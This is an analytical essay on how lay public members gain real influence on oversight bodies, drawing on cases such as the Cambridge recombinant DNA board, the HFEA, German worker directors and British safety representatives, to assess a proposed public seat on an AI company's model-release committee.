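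Suppose a nurse serves as the public member of a committee that reviews an AI company's new model. If she votes against the release and the committee keeps its votes secret, the company can still truthfully announce that a committee with a public member reviewed the model, using her participation to support a decision she opposed. She could resign, but the company could then choose her successor. Requiring the committee to publish its votes and any dissent alongside the decision would make it much harder for the company to misuse her participation. Her presence would also give the public a sound reason for trust if she had seen the evidence and had been able to delay the release.

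### Safeguards

The FDA appoints and trains its lay members, and its own staff review the evidence, so even a lay member with ties to a drug company's charity work has a government agency between her and the company. If she sat on a committee inside an AI company, that company could pay for her seat, her training and the information she received.

Disclosure would do little about this, because it only lets other people discount an opinion, and everyone would already know that the AI company paid the nurse. Kanter and Mankowitz recommend a clearer form and public waivers, which would be easy improvements at the FDA, where the ties are hard to see. Here, disclosure would be more useful for revealing other ties, such as a grant to a charity the nurse helps to run. The company should have to declare these as well, since in two of the studies that Khabsa and colleagues reviewed, only about a quarter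 of the sponsorships that patient organisations disclosed exactly matched the companies' records.

A stricter option is to ban people who take industry money. Yale Journal on Regulation's *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy* discusses a proposal to exclude industry-funded speakers from the FDA's public hearings, and considers a complete ban a stretch on practical and legal grounds. Banning them from committee seats raises fewer difficulties, because nobody is entitled to a seat. Among patient organisations, a strict rule would leave few candidates, since a median of only 3% say they refuse industry money. But an AI committee that wanted a school nurse could choose from a very large number who have never had anything to do with an AI company.

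Somebody would still have to pay the nurse. Khabsa and colleagues favour public funding, and also report a recommendation that patient groups take money from several companies rather than one. The 2014 study of FDA votes seems to support that recommendation, because members with ties to competing companies showed no clear bias. But a drug company may gain when a committee rejects its rival's product, so those members' interests may have cancelled out. AI companies, however, would all benefit from a lenient rule on testing. If they pooled their money, the nurse would have less reason to favour any one of them but might still go easy on the industry. A public body could collect the money as a compulsory levy and set her pay, so that no company could cut it after a vote it disliked. Industry money doesn't always buy agreement, and a citizens' council in Alaska has disagreed with the oil industry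 that funds it.

The same public body could pay a university to run the course and could hire an auditor who reported to the whole committee. Each of these would reduce the company's influence in a different way. An independent auditor might matter more than an independent salary, because a nurse with a public salary who read only the company's summary would be in much the same position as the residents of Providence.

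If the nurse served a single fixed term of four years, she would have no reason to please whoever decided on reappointments, although she might still hope for a job at the company. A ban on working for AI companies for some years afterwards would help with that. Rotation goes further by replacing members before they form close friendships with staff, but it also removes them just as they become good at the work. The AIDS activists needed years to learn their work. Overlapping terms, in which an experienced lay member always serves beside a new one, seem a sensible compromise, but none of the research above compares short and long terms.

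Arnstein thought a constituency mattered most, an organised group that can instruct its representatives and replace them. In Philadelphia, residents threatened to protest against the city's Model Cities application unless they got time to rewrite parts of it. Their federation of neighbourhood groups won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, which paid for its own planners and organisers. The committee could not send a plan to the city council until it had settled any differences with the federation. Only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared power to a significant degree, and in all but one of them residents had forced the city to do so.

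The people frontier AI might harm have no such federation. A nurses' union could nominate the school nurse and recall her, but she would then have a duty to nurses in particular. Constituents can also push a representative towards a worse decision, as when the activist at the ddC hearing voted for a drug without seeing evidence that it worked. Secrecy would also make it hard for the union to judge her votes, because she could not describe the test results behind them. She could at least report how often she had asked for more evidence, how often she had received it, and how she had voted.

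## What happened when lay people could approve or stop research?

Most of the lay people described so far judged a drug, a budget or a neighbourhood plan. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked nine residents to work out whether scientists at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could safely go ahead with a powerful new kind of research, a task closer to the school nurse's. Lay people also hold a majority on Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses work on human embryos, and every American research ethics committee must include a lay member.

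### How Cambridge came to halt the research

Recombinant DNA research joins DNA from different organisms, often by inserting a gene into bacteria, which then copy it. In the early 1970s some biologists feared that an altered microbe could escape and cause disease. They paused the riskiest experiments in 1974 and met the next year at Asilomar, in California, to agree on precautions. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, issued guidelines based largely on those precautions. The guidelines ranked laboratories by security from P1 to P4, the highest, and required some experiments to use weakened bacteria that would probably die if they escaped.

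When Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, it announced a public meeting in a newspaper's classified section without mentioning recombinant DNA, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025). Scientists who thought the research unsafe invited a city councillor to a later discussion, and the local press covered the story. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a longtime opponent of the university, then called hearings.

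Eminent scientists contradicted one another in front of the councillors. One councillor, David Clem, soon realised that he could not evaluate the scientific risk, so he looked instead at how the guidelines had been made. In recordings of the hearings included in the Distillations podcast episode *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), he objects that people with an interest in an activity shouldn't also regulate it. A lay person can recognise this conflict of interest without knowing any biology, but recognising it doesn't show whether the rules are good.

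Vellucci proposed a two-year ban on all recombinant DNA work. The council instead voted five to four to stop only P3 and P4 experiments for three months, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Science for the People was a left-wing group of scientists, some of whom opposed the Harvard laboratory. The council also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the danger and extended the moratorium into 1977 while the board finished its work.

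### The nine members

The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the board. Some people wanted a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral residents, and others wanted biologists. In a letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) rejected the mixture because the partisans would try to sway everyone else. He rejected the biologists because it would be hard to find any who had not already formed a view.

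The nine members included a structural engineer, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a businessman who had been mayor, a former councillor, a member of a neighbourhood committee, a public health nurse, and Sheldon Krimsky, who worked on environmental policy at Tufts University. The other two were doctors, one a specialist in infectious diseases. They were lay people only in the sense that none did research in biology. According to *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), one of the doctors, the city's health commissioner, began as chair but gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, leaving eight voting members.

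Sullivan asked them only whether P3 research could harm public health in the city. They could request reports and laboratory plans from the universities, take evidence from anyone, and hire scientific consultants if he agreed. They could give advice, but the council would decide. P3 work stayed on hold in the meantime, so both universities had good reason to cooperate.

### Questioning the experts

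The board heard 75 hours of evidence from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. It met twice a week for just over four months, an average of roughly three hours a meeting. The witnesses included NIH officials, well-known supporters of the research, its critics, and laboratory technicians.

Members ran the board like a jury, according to the local news site Cambridge Day. *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the genetic engineering debate, describes them cross-examining experts for and against the research. In comments that Park and Thacher published, Krimsky said the questioning revealed that many safety claims rested on analogies, deductions from evolutionary theory, or large extrapolations from little data. Some members doubted that test results obtained under ideal conditions would hold up in ordinary laboratory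 work. The board also noticed that the NIH guidelines concentrated on short-term dangers, although some illnesses take years to appear.

Krimsky was defending his own board, but scientists on opposite sides of the dispute praised it too. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* quotes the Harvard biologist George Wald, who opposed the research, as saying that the board had done an important and successful job of educating itself. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, was also impressed.

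The board members may have responded to more than the evidence. According to Cambridge Day, supporters of the research had both the existing data and the more polished argument on their side. Waddell (1990), in *The role of Pathos in the decision-making process*, uses the board as an example to argue that emotional appeals play a vital part in science policy. Waddell doesn't treat this as a defect. Residents' fears are relevant to how much risk a city should accept, but they are a poor guide to factual questions such as whether a bacterium can survive in a sewer.

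### What the city enacted

The board unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead, with more precautions than the NIH required. In February 1977 the council voted 9–0 to enact almost all of the board's recommendations. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, whereas the NIH could impose them only on researchers it funded.

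The ordinance added several conditions. All P3 experiments had to use bacteria weakened to a standard called EK2. Institutions had to train their laboratory staff, test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, check whether the organisms were surviving in workers' bodies, and report unusual illnesses. Each institution's safety committee had to include a community member from outside the institution. A new city committee would review every proposal and visit laboratories. The city banned anything riskier than P3 work with EK2 bacteria, and it could fine an offender $200 a day or close the laboratory.

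This is one of the clearest cases of lay people having meaningful influence over research. Without the board, the universities would probably have worked under the looser NIH rules, or the council might have passed a longer ban. But the board shares the credit with a combative mayor and the scientists who first raised the alarm.

Daniel Hayes, who had taken over as chair, said that the members' main technical condition, the EK2 rule, came from a study at the University of Michigan. Meselson objected that the board's rules would have been safe enough for P4 experiments, and he didn't think any of the 12 other NIH-funded sites required EK2 bacteria in P3 laboratories. Hayes thought the rule added caution "at not much trouble to the researcher", but some researchers disagreed. David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning virologist at MIT, complained that he wanted to do experiments that the NIH allowed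 but the city did not. Scheffler reports that some Harvard biologists had to look for lab space elsewhere.

Nobody can tell whether the extra precautions prevented an accident. Later experiments suggested that the early fears were exaggerated, the NIH relaxed its rules, and Harvard never used its new laboratory for recombinant DNA. But the board had to decide before most of that evidence existed, and it let the research continue. This is some evidence that lay people will not block every technology that frightens them.

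Park and Thacher, by contrast, criticised the board for not asking who would profit from genetic engineering and how people would use it, though they thought no citizens' committee could have gone that far without a larger political movement behind it. The board agreed that the research raised wider questions but said they were outside its remit. An AI company could limit its committee in the same way, by asking the nurse whether a model is secure enough to release but never whether the company should have built it.

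In 1978 the city accidentally repealed the ordinance, and by 1979 its permanent committee had lost too many members to enforce the rules. The error came to light in 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen asked to open a laboratory. The original board met again and learned that many buildings near the site used old wooden sewer pipes, which were notorious for leaking into basements. Biogen assured the board that it would sterilise its waste before releasing it, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

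### Britain's lay majority

The UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) has licensed fertility clinics and embryo research since 1991. Creating or keeping a human embryo outside the body without a licence is a crime, so work the HFEA refuses to license cannot legally go ahead. Parliament set up the authority after an inquiry led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which recommended in 1984 that a lay person chair it.

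By law, nobody can be chair or deputy chair who has ever been a doctor, worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, or helped to commission or fund research on them. People from these groups must fill at least a third of the other seats but fewer than half. The UK Government uses the same categories to define a "professional" member when it advertises vacancies. Under this rule, a school nurse would count as lay and could be chair. It seems that a geneticist who had worked only on mice could too. Past chairs include the lawyer Ruth Deech and the historian Lisa Jardine, who had no professional stake in embryo research but were not typical members of the public.

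The HFEA's decisions on mitochondrial donation show how its members use expert advice. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe or fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, embryologists move the main DNA from the mother's egg, before or just after fertilisation, into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. A girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children, so a mistake could affect several generations.

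The HFEA convened a panel of scientists, which reviewed the evidence on mitochondrial donation four times between 2011 and 2016. The panel first asked for more experiments. In 2014 it reported no evidence that the techniques were unsafe, which is weaker than finding evidence that they were safe. Parliament voted to allow mitochondrial donation in 2015. In late 2016 the panel recommended cautious use for women whom existing embryo tests were unlikely to help, and the HFEA's members agreed. The HFEA licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017, but the clinic must still apply for permission for each patient. With written advice from specialists in mitochondrial disease, a committee decides whether a child would otherwise be at significant risk of serious illness. By July 2025 the Newcastle team had reported eight births.

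Scientists told the lay members how much researchers knew about the behavior of faulty mitochondria in an embryo, and Parliament decided whether the treatment was acceptable in principle. The members had to judge whether the remaining uncertainty was tolerable for families with few other options. They had years to do it, and the authority, rather than the clinic, chose the advisers. An AI committee could divide the work the same way, but somebody would have to take Parliament's place and decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable.

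The lay majority's effect is difficult to judge. The HFEA publishes reasons for its decisions but generally doesn't say whether lay and professional members disagreed. Also, under the HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026), a Licence Committee and an Executive Licensing Panel handle licensing, so a lay majority on the full authority doesn't guarantee one on the body that decides an application.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the HFEA. Some fertility doctors, including Robert Winston, a member of the House of Lords, have found it bureaucratic and intrusive. In 2010 the government planned to give the HFEA's work to other regulators, but later dropped the idea. Opponents of embryo research complain that the HFEA hardly ever refuses a research licence. That could mean it is too lenient, or that scientists don't apply for licences they know it will refuse.

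The HFEA has also been slow to tell the public what happened after its decisions. People learned of the first British births from mitochondrial donation in 2023, after The Guardian made a freedom-of-information request, and the HFEA would say only that there had been fewer than five. Protecting the families' privacy was a good reason to withhold details, but outsiders had to wait until 2025 for medical results that would help them judge whether the HFEA had been right.

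### One or two seats on an ethics committee

In the United States, a research ethics committee called an institutional review board must approve most federally funded research on people before it begins. The committee can demand changes, refuse permission or halt a study already under way, and the institution's managers can't overrule a refusal. It needs at least five members, including one non-scientist and one person with no other tie to the institution. The same person can fill both roles.

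A committee cannot vote at a full meeting unless a non-scientist is present. In theory, a lone lay member could therefore stop a vote by leaving the room, which is more than the nurse could do on her nine-person committee. But the institution can appoint a substitute, and a member who kept walking out would probably not stay on the committee long.

*Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* summarises studies of how these members experience the job, which have produced mixed results. The 28 non-scientists on the NIH's 14 committees said they contributed actively to decisions and that other members listened to them. At academic health centres, however, non-scientists and unaffiliated members felt badly prepared and not respected. Committee members of all kinds were unsure what these two roles were for.

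The NIH's committees averaged two non-scientists each, so many of the non-scientists may have had an ally, but they could also have had better training or more considerate colleagues. Both groups described their own experience, which doesn't establish how often lay members speak, lead a review or change the outcome.

Most of the NIH's non-scientists felt their main responsibility was to review the consent documents, which explain a study to the people who might join it. This is useful work, and someone without scientific training may be the best judge of whether a form makes sense. But a member who concentrates on the form may leave the scientists to decide whether the experiment is worth its risks. An AI company could similarly ask the nurse to check its public safety report for clarity, and leave the decision about the release to everyone else.

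Some community members are not lay people. Butcher (2020), in *Community Member's Perspective*, describes joining a Louisiana hospital's committee to represent the public after more than 50 years as a research scientist, 25 of them as a scientific member of such committees. The hospital gained an experienced reviewer, but it could fill a public seat with another scientist because the rule requires only an outsider. *Professional and academic profile of the Brazilian research ethics committees*, which surveyed 84 committee chairs, reports that community representatives are especially hard to retain, as earlier research in Brazil and the United States had found.

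### Why the Cambridge residents had more influence

| | Cambridge board | HFEA | US research ethics committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay members | All nine, if "lay" means not a research biologist | More than half | Often one or two |
| Mandate | One question about the city's health | Licences for clinics, treatments and research | Whether each study protects its participants |
| Time | About 100 hours on that question | Permanent, with years for a major new technique | Permanent, often with several studies at each meeting |
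| Staff and advice | Consultants, and witnesses from both sides | Its own staff, inspectors and expert panels | Usually the institution's own office |
| Power | Advice, while the research was on hold | A legally required licence | Approval, changes or refusal |
| Status | Chosen by the city, with the press watching | Government appointees with a lay chair | Appointed by the institution whose research they review |

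An ethics committee can stop a study and the Cambridge board could not, yet the board's members clearly affected the outcome, while many lay members of ethics committees felt that nobody took them seriously. Legal power therefore does not explain the differences in lay members' influence, but the proportion of lay members probably explains part of them. On the Cambridge board and at the HFEA, specialists have to persuade the lay members to get their way, whereas the lay member of an ethics committee, like the one or two on an American drug committee, usually has to persuade the specialists.

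Time may matter as much. A committee that met for three hours a month would need almost three years to spend 100 hours on one question, even if it didn't have dozens of other studies to review. The Cambridge residents could keep returning to a question until they understood the answers. They also heard from scientists who disagreed and were eager to point out gaps in each other's arguments.

These comparisons involve only three kinds of body, which differ in many ways, so nobody can separate the effect of numbers from that of time or status. The Cambridge board may also have been lucky in its members. Park and Thacher admired its work but warned that the result depended on a city manager willing to choose independent people. A different manager could have filled the nine seats with friends of Harvard or supporters of the mayor.

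### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The historian Luis Campos sees similarities between the Cambridge dispute and today's arguments about AI. In Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, he observes that people often make sense of new technologies, and weigh their prospects and risks, in familiar ways. But the Cambridge board had several advantages that an AI committee would lack.

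The Cambridge board dealt with laboratories in one city. Massachusetts cities had long had the power to stop activities that might make residents ill, and Harvard and MIT could not easily move. The board's members also lived near the danger. An AI company, by contrast, can train a model in one state and offer it to users around the world, so no city has authority over everyone involved. Even in the 1970s, some researchers avoided the rules. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, a founder of Biogen, did important gene-cloning experiments in Britain because he feared that Cambridge's regulations would delay him.

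The city also had time to deliberate. It held up the research for about seven months, which cost Harvard little because its P3 laboratory would not be ready until May or June 1977. The delay affected MIT more because it already had suitable laboratories. An AI company could have replaced a model by the time a lay board had heard 75 hours of evidence about it.

Commercial pressure was weaker in 1976, although two scientists had already filed for a patent on the basic technique and others were looking for investors. Most of the research still took place at universities, which wanted grants and discoveries but had no product to launch. When Biogen arrived in 1980, Sullivan told the city's revived safety committee that its job was "not to obstruct" biotechnology. By 1982 even Vellucci wanted the industry's jobs and taxes. The head of another company, the Genetics Institute, said Vellucci warned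 him privately that he would attack the firm at a public hearing but wanted it to come to the city.

Companies sometimes accepted the rules willingly. Lipson (2003), in *The Cambridge Model*, argues that public oversight was good for business as well as for residents, and Scheffler found support for this in Biogen's internal documents. Biogen's managers preferred Cambridge, with its strict rules, to a nearby city that might suddenly ban their work. AI companies might also value predictable rules, but Biogen also accepted Cambridge's because its scientists wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT.

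Biogen rejected an annual public review of its permit because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building that the city could then close. The council settled for an annual inspection. Cambridge Day reports that the 1981 rules also replaced the review of individual experiments with a general permit. An AI company would have similar reasons to want a lasting approval, but it can retrain a model or loosen its safeguards afterwards, so the system in use might no longer be the one that lay representatives approved.

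## What powers and resources turn a seat into influence?

Giving a seat or a power to some organisations and withholding it from similar ones would be a cleaner test than comparing the Cambridge board with the HFEA and American ethics committees. Governments have come close to running this test with employees. A worker on a company's board, or a union member who inspects a factory for hazards, often has no professional training in finance or safety engineering but has to question people who do. Unlike the school nurse on an AI committee, these employees know the workplace at first hand.

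### Worker directors in Germany

German stock corporations have two boards. An executive board runs the business, while a supervisory board appoints and can dismiss the executives and takes part in major decisions such as large investments. Until 1994, employees elected at least a third of the supervisory board in almost every stock corporation, however small. In August that year, Germany dropped the requirement for new stock corporations with up to 500 employees but kept it for existing ones, so whether a small firm had to have worker directors could depend on whether it registered in July or September.

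*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compared 229 stock corporations founded within two years of the cutoff. It found no sign that founders had timed their registration to avoid worker directors, so firms on either side of the cutoff should have been alike in other respects. After adjusting for differences in staff, it estimated that firms with worker directors paid between 0.4% and 2.3% more. Chance could easily explain that gap, and the simpler comparisons rule out a gain above 4%. Pay was no more equal inside these firms, and workers got no larger share of the firm's income.

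The worker directors did no visible harm either. In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that workers with a say in governance would drain a company's assets and scare off investors. In the German data, firms with worker directors had, if anything, more capital, and each worker produced 2% to 8% more. This should only modestly reassure an AI company that fears lay members would ruin its business, because these directors had little power over company decisions.

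Jäger and colleagues point out that shareholders always keep a majority and that supervisory boards do not set wages directly. Worker directors also owe their legal duty to the company rather than to the employees who elected them. If the nurse sat on a committee of the company's board with one vote in nine, she would be in much the same position.

*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) adds that countries with worker directors already have a lot of informal consultation at work, so a formal seat may add little. That explanation is more encouraging for the nurse, because the public has almost no informal say inside AI companies and her seat might therefore add more than a German worker's does.

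Wages are also a narrow measure of influence. *Codetermination and power in the workplace*, published by the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, collects interviews and surveys that show where worker directors have influence. Over 90% of Swedish directors said worker representatives had a large impact on decisions about working conditions. But fewer than 5% of Finnish representatives reported any influence over strategy, production, outsourcing or investment. One French representative had "never managed to overturn a vote" since 1999, and a Finnish one said management had usually decided before the subject reached the meeting. If an AI committee worked the same way, the nurse might improve how the company handles users' complaints but have no effect on whether it releases the model.

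These directors do gain information. In 1991, Finland introduced worker representation on the boards of firms with at least 150 employees. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer) found that this slightly raised productivity and firms' chances of survival. Its interviews suggest that the change improved the flow of information rather than giving workers more power. Jäger and Schoefer think such softer arrangements can benefit both sides (*Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, 2026). However, information that helps a company run better does not necessarily help anyone keep it in check.

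### When workers hold half the seats

In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half the supervisory board, but the chair, who normally represents the shareholders, can break a tie. Kim, Maug and Schneider (2016) found in *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism* that these companies protected skilled employees, but not unskilled workers, from layoffs when the rest of the industry was in trouble. The skilled employees earned 3.3% less, which the researchers interpret as the price of that protection. Shareholders were no better or worse off.

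This suggests that workers can gain more from half the seats than from a third, but the evidence is weaker than for the 1994 reform. Companies with more than 2,000 employees differ from smaller ones in other ways, and a company can cross the threshold by hiring or firing. Workers have true parity, with no casting vote for shareholders, only in coal, iron and steel. Jäger and colleagues cite an early study that found a 6% rise in wages there after parity began in 1951, but it relied on industry-wide averages. So the measured effects grow as workers get closer to being able to block a decision, but the comparisons behind them become less reliable.

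### The reply from the works councils

Defenders of worker directors object that a board seat is only half of the German system. Employees can also elect a works council, a workplace committee whose agreement the employer needs on matters such as working hours and staff monitoring. In one survey of worker directors, 87% also sat on a local works council. Directors who hold both positions can learn of a plan at the board and use the council's legal powers to respond. Böckler Impuls' *Doppelpass der Mitbestimmung* (2023) compares this combination to a one-two pass in football.

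According to the magazine, *Betriebsrat und mitbestimmter Aufsichtsrat* (Behrens, 2022) uses a 2018 survey of works councils to compare workplaces where works councillors also sat on the company's board with workplaces that had no worker directors.

| What works councils reported | Works councillors on the board | No worker directors |
|---|---|---|
| Employer had left its collective wage agreement | 6% | 20% |
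| Employer carried out safety risk assessments | almost 95% | about 82% |
| Employer withheld necessary information | about 13% | 20% |

Every workplace in the survey had a works council, so the gaps might show what the board seat adds. But the law requires worker directors mainly at larger companies, which may be more likely to carry out risk assessments anyway. The foundation behind the magazine is also close to the trade unions, and the works councils answered the survey.

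Jäger and colleagues tested the same idea with the 1994 reform. In industries where works councils were common, worker directors were associated with average wages about 10% to 12% higher, but the difference shrank to between 3% and 4% after adjusting for who the firms employed. The estimates weakly support the defenders' view, but most of them could be due to chance.

There is better evidence that works councillors themselves can change decisions. Larger councils have members whom the employer must release from their normal jobs, on full pay, to represent staff. *Worker Representatives* (Budde, Dohmen and colleagues, 2024) compared workplaces where a blue-collar representative of this kind retired with workplaces where a white-collar one did, and also examined elections that sharply changed a council's make-up. With more blue-collar representatives, annual staff turnover fell by about 0.8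 percentage points from 11%, entirely because fewer workers left for unemployment. Blue-collar workers worry more about losing their jobs, and their representatives seem to have acted on that worry.

The study shows that the choice of representative matters on a body with real powers and full-time members. It also gives some reason to doubt that pay always makes representatives compliant, because the blue-collar representatives protected their colleagues' jobs even though their own earnings rose after their election. It cannot show what the powers themselves achieved, because all these councils had similar legal powers.

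### Safety representatives in Britain

British trade unions can appoint safety representatives in workplaces where the employer recognises the union. Since 1978 the law has given these representatives much of what the nurse would need. According to *What rights do safety reps have*, a guide from the TUC, the national union federation, they get paid time for their duties and training and can inspect the workplace every three months. The guide says they can also see the accident book, risk assessments and inspectors' reports. If two of them ask in writing, the employer must set up a safety committee. But they cannot order a change. *Inspections of the workplace*, guidance from the regulator, HSE, tells employers to consider a representative's findings and decide what to do about them.

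In 1995 Barry Reilly and colleagues published what became the standard evidence that union safety committees work. They used a 1990 survey of 432 private factories to estimate that there were 10.6 serious injuries per 1,000 employees where managers handled safety alone, and 5.7 fewer where unions chose all the worker representatives on a safety committee. The government's safety bodies and the unions repeatedly cited this result as showing that union safety committees halve injuries, and the TUC's *The Union Effect* still does.

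Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, could not reproduce the result using the same survey. The original model had 42 variables for 432 factories, so some categories contained only a handful of cases, and small differences in how the researchers sorted the factories changed the result. They then tried simpler models and a later survey.

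| Analysis | Injuries per 1,000, managers alone | Injuries per 1,000, workers represented | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reilly's original, 1990 survey | 10.6 | 4.9 (union-chosen committee) | Yes |
| Attempt to repeat it | 5.1 | 4.5 (union-chosen committee) | No |
| Simpler model, 1990 survey | 3.4 | 2.9 | Just misses |
| Simpler model, 1998 survey | 16.3 | 15.6 | No |
| 1998 survey, adjusted for reverse causation | 36 | 26 | Yes |

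The 1998 survey counted more kinds of injury, which probably explains most of the jump in the rates. The last row adjusts for the possibility that dangerous workplaces may be more likely to have unions and safety committees in the first place. Litwin (2000), in *Trade Unions and Industrial Injury in Great Britain*, concluded that unions gravitate to accident-prone workplaces and then reduce injuries there. But the size of the effect is hard to trust, because both adjusted rates are far above the 16 injuries per 1,000 that the survey recorded across manufacturing.

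Other researchers got mixed results from the 1998 survey, and one pair found more reported injuries and illnesses where workers had representatives. This may be because active representatives persuade colleagues to report accidents. An AI committee could face the same difficulty, because a good lay member might increase the number of recorded incidents.

Nichols and colleagues concluded in 2004 only that employers should not leave safety to management alone. The same team reanalysed the 1990 survey with better statistical methods in *Trade Unions, institutional mediation and industrial safety* (Nichols, Walters and Tasiran, 2007), and the results favoured workplaces with representatives and with union input into their safety committees. The evidence as a whole points towards some benefit, but the claim that union committees halve injuries is not reliable enough to quote.

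The survey data also do little to explain why some representatives achieve more than others. Walters, Nichols and colleagues (2005) studied ten cases in the chemical and construction industries for *The role and effectiveness of safety representatives*, a report to the safety regulator. They found that representatives needed strong laws, outside inspectors, committed managers, and a union behind them. Most of the cases lacked these conditions, although representatives had the same legal rights across the country.

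### Enforcing a right that already exists

A randomised trial in Bangladesh comes closest to isolating the effect of enforcement. The law there already required safety committees in clothing factories. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), Boudreau worked with 29 international clothing companies that agreed to make their suppliers comply. Half the factories entered the programme immediately and the other half 11 months later, according to Columbia Business School (2020). The committees inspected their factories, drew up plans to fix the problems they found, and trained other workers. A factory that did not cooperate risked losing its customers.

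Enforcement improved compliance with the law and factory safety without measurably reducing wages, jobs or productivity. But badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. The trial tested enforcement, inspections and training as a package, so it can't show which of them produced the results. Still, the factories that had to wait were under the same law but had no customer who would punish them for ignoring it.

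### An industry that pays for its critics

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Residents wanted a permanent say in how the industry operated, which led to the creation of the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council. Its members are towns, Alaska Native organisations, fishing groups and others with an interest in the area, and each chooses its own representative on the board.

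The council signed a contract in 1990 with Alyeska, which runs the Trans-Alaska pipeline and its tanker terminal for the oil companies. The contract guarantees the council's independence, gives it access to the terminal, and requires Alyeska to fund the council for as long as oil flows through the pipeline. The funding began at $2 million a year and has since risen to roughly $4 million. It pays for a professional staff, who support committees of volunteers, and for research by scientists whom the council selects. Since 1993, for example, the council has monitored oil pollution in mussels and sediment.

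The council's research was useful in a dispute over air pollution. Tankers loading at the terminal gave off vapour containing benzene, which can cause leukaemia. In the early 1990s, Alyeska and the council disagreed about how much of the benzene in the town of Valdez came from the terminal, and the council's consultants challenged the company's study. The council pressed for equipment to capture the vapour, and Alyeska installed it at two loading berths in 1998. By then a federal rule required it, so the council shares the credit with the Environmental Protection Agency.

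The council has been less successful over dispersants, chemicals that break up an oil slick. After years of watching trials and sponsoring research, it concluded in 2006 that nobody should use them on spills in its region. Government plans still let officials approve their use. The council can publish its objections and its evidence but has no vote on the decision.

This is only one case, and the spill gave local people unusual political strength when they negotiated the contract. But the case shows that industry money need not silence critics if the payer cannot easily withdraw it or choose who receives it. Four million dollars a year would be trivial for a leading AI company. The nurse's committee could use such a budget to hire its own testers, but only if the company had to give them access to the model.

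The American law passed after the spill also set out a standard form for citizens' councils, under which the industry must give written reasons when it rejects a recommendation. The Prince William Sound council instead operates under its contract, which the law allows as an alternative. Written reasons would not have stopped officials from keeping dispersants as an option, but they create a record that others can check.

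### The agency above FINRA

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is modeled on FINRA, where the public governors can in principle outvote the brokers. But FINRA's board meets in private and does not publish how each governor voted, and no known study compares its decisions with and without public governors.

The history of FINRA's predecessor suggests that the government agency overseeing it mattered at least as much. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide and cost investors money. The National Association of Securities Dealers was supposed to police those dealers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and found in 1996 that the association had failed. In the settlement, the association agreed to draw at least half its board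 from outside the industry and to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years.

The board gained its strong public presence partly because the SEC had caught the self-regulator neglecting its job. The SEC still reviews FINRA's rules, can change them, inspects its work, and hears appeals against its penalties. Both bodies can fail, as they did when they missed Bernard Madoff's enormous fraud until it collapsed in 2008. But the SEC could step in if FINRA's public governors were too lenient with brokers, whereas nobody could do so at an AI self-regulator without a comparable agency above it.

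### Ranking the powers

No study has tested the effect of giving lay representatives each of these powers separately, so any ranking depends on judgement. The ranking below starts with the powers that seem to make the most difference. The evidence is strongest for the bottom of the ranking, because the German reform let researchers measure the effect of minority seats.

| Rank | Power | Evidence | Strength of the evidence |
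|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocking minority | Half-worker boards protected skilled jobs (Kim and colleagues); Philadelphia residents could hold up the city's plans | Suggestive; even half a German board lacks a true block |
| 2 | Duty to answer, with a penalty for ignoring it | Enforced safety committees improved factories (Boudreau) | A randomised trial, but of a whole package |
| 3 | Right to hire experts | The Alaskan council challenged Alyeska's pollution study; Philadelphia residents hired planners | Individual cases |
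| 4 | Right to documents | Worker directors see board papers, yet wages barely moved (Jäger and colleagues) | Good evidence that information alone is not enough |
| 5 | Right to publish dissent | The Alaskan council publishes its objections, and officials still allow dispersants | Nobody has measured the effect |
| 6 | A single minority vote | No clear effect on wages in Germany; lay members rarely decide votes at the FDA | The best measured |

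A blocking minority needs more than one seat. If the nurse's committee had three lay members and required seven of nine votes to approve a release, those three could block it together. The company would then have a reason to settle their objections before the vote, just as the TVA had a reason to listen to the agricultural colleges. The lay members might also block a safe model for a bad reason, so a committee could limit the block to a fixed period or let a public body overrule it.

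The duty to answer ranks second, but only because breaking it carries a penalty. Without that penalty, the nurse would be in the position of a British safety representative, whose employer can consider the findings and then do nothing. An AI company could promise her written answers and send a paragraph of reassurance each time. Her questions would be much harder to ignore if a regulator could delay the release until she got a proper reply.

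A lay member would need these powers in a different order from their order of importance. An expert she hired would have nothing to examine without the company's documents, and three lay members who had seen neither the documents nor an expert's analysis would have little basis for deciding when to block a decision.

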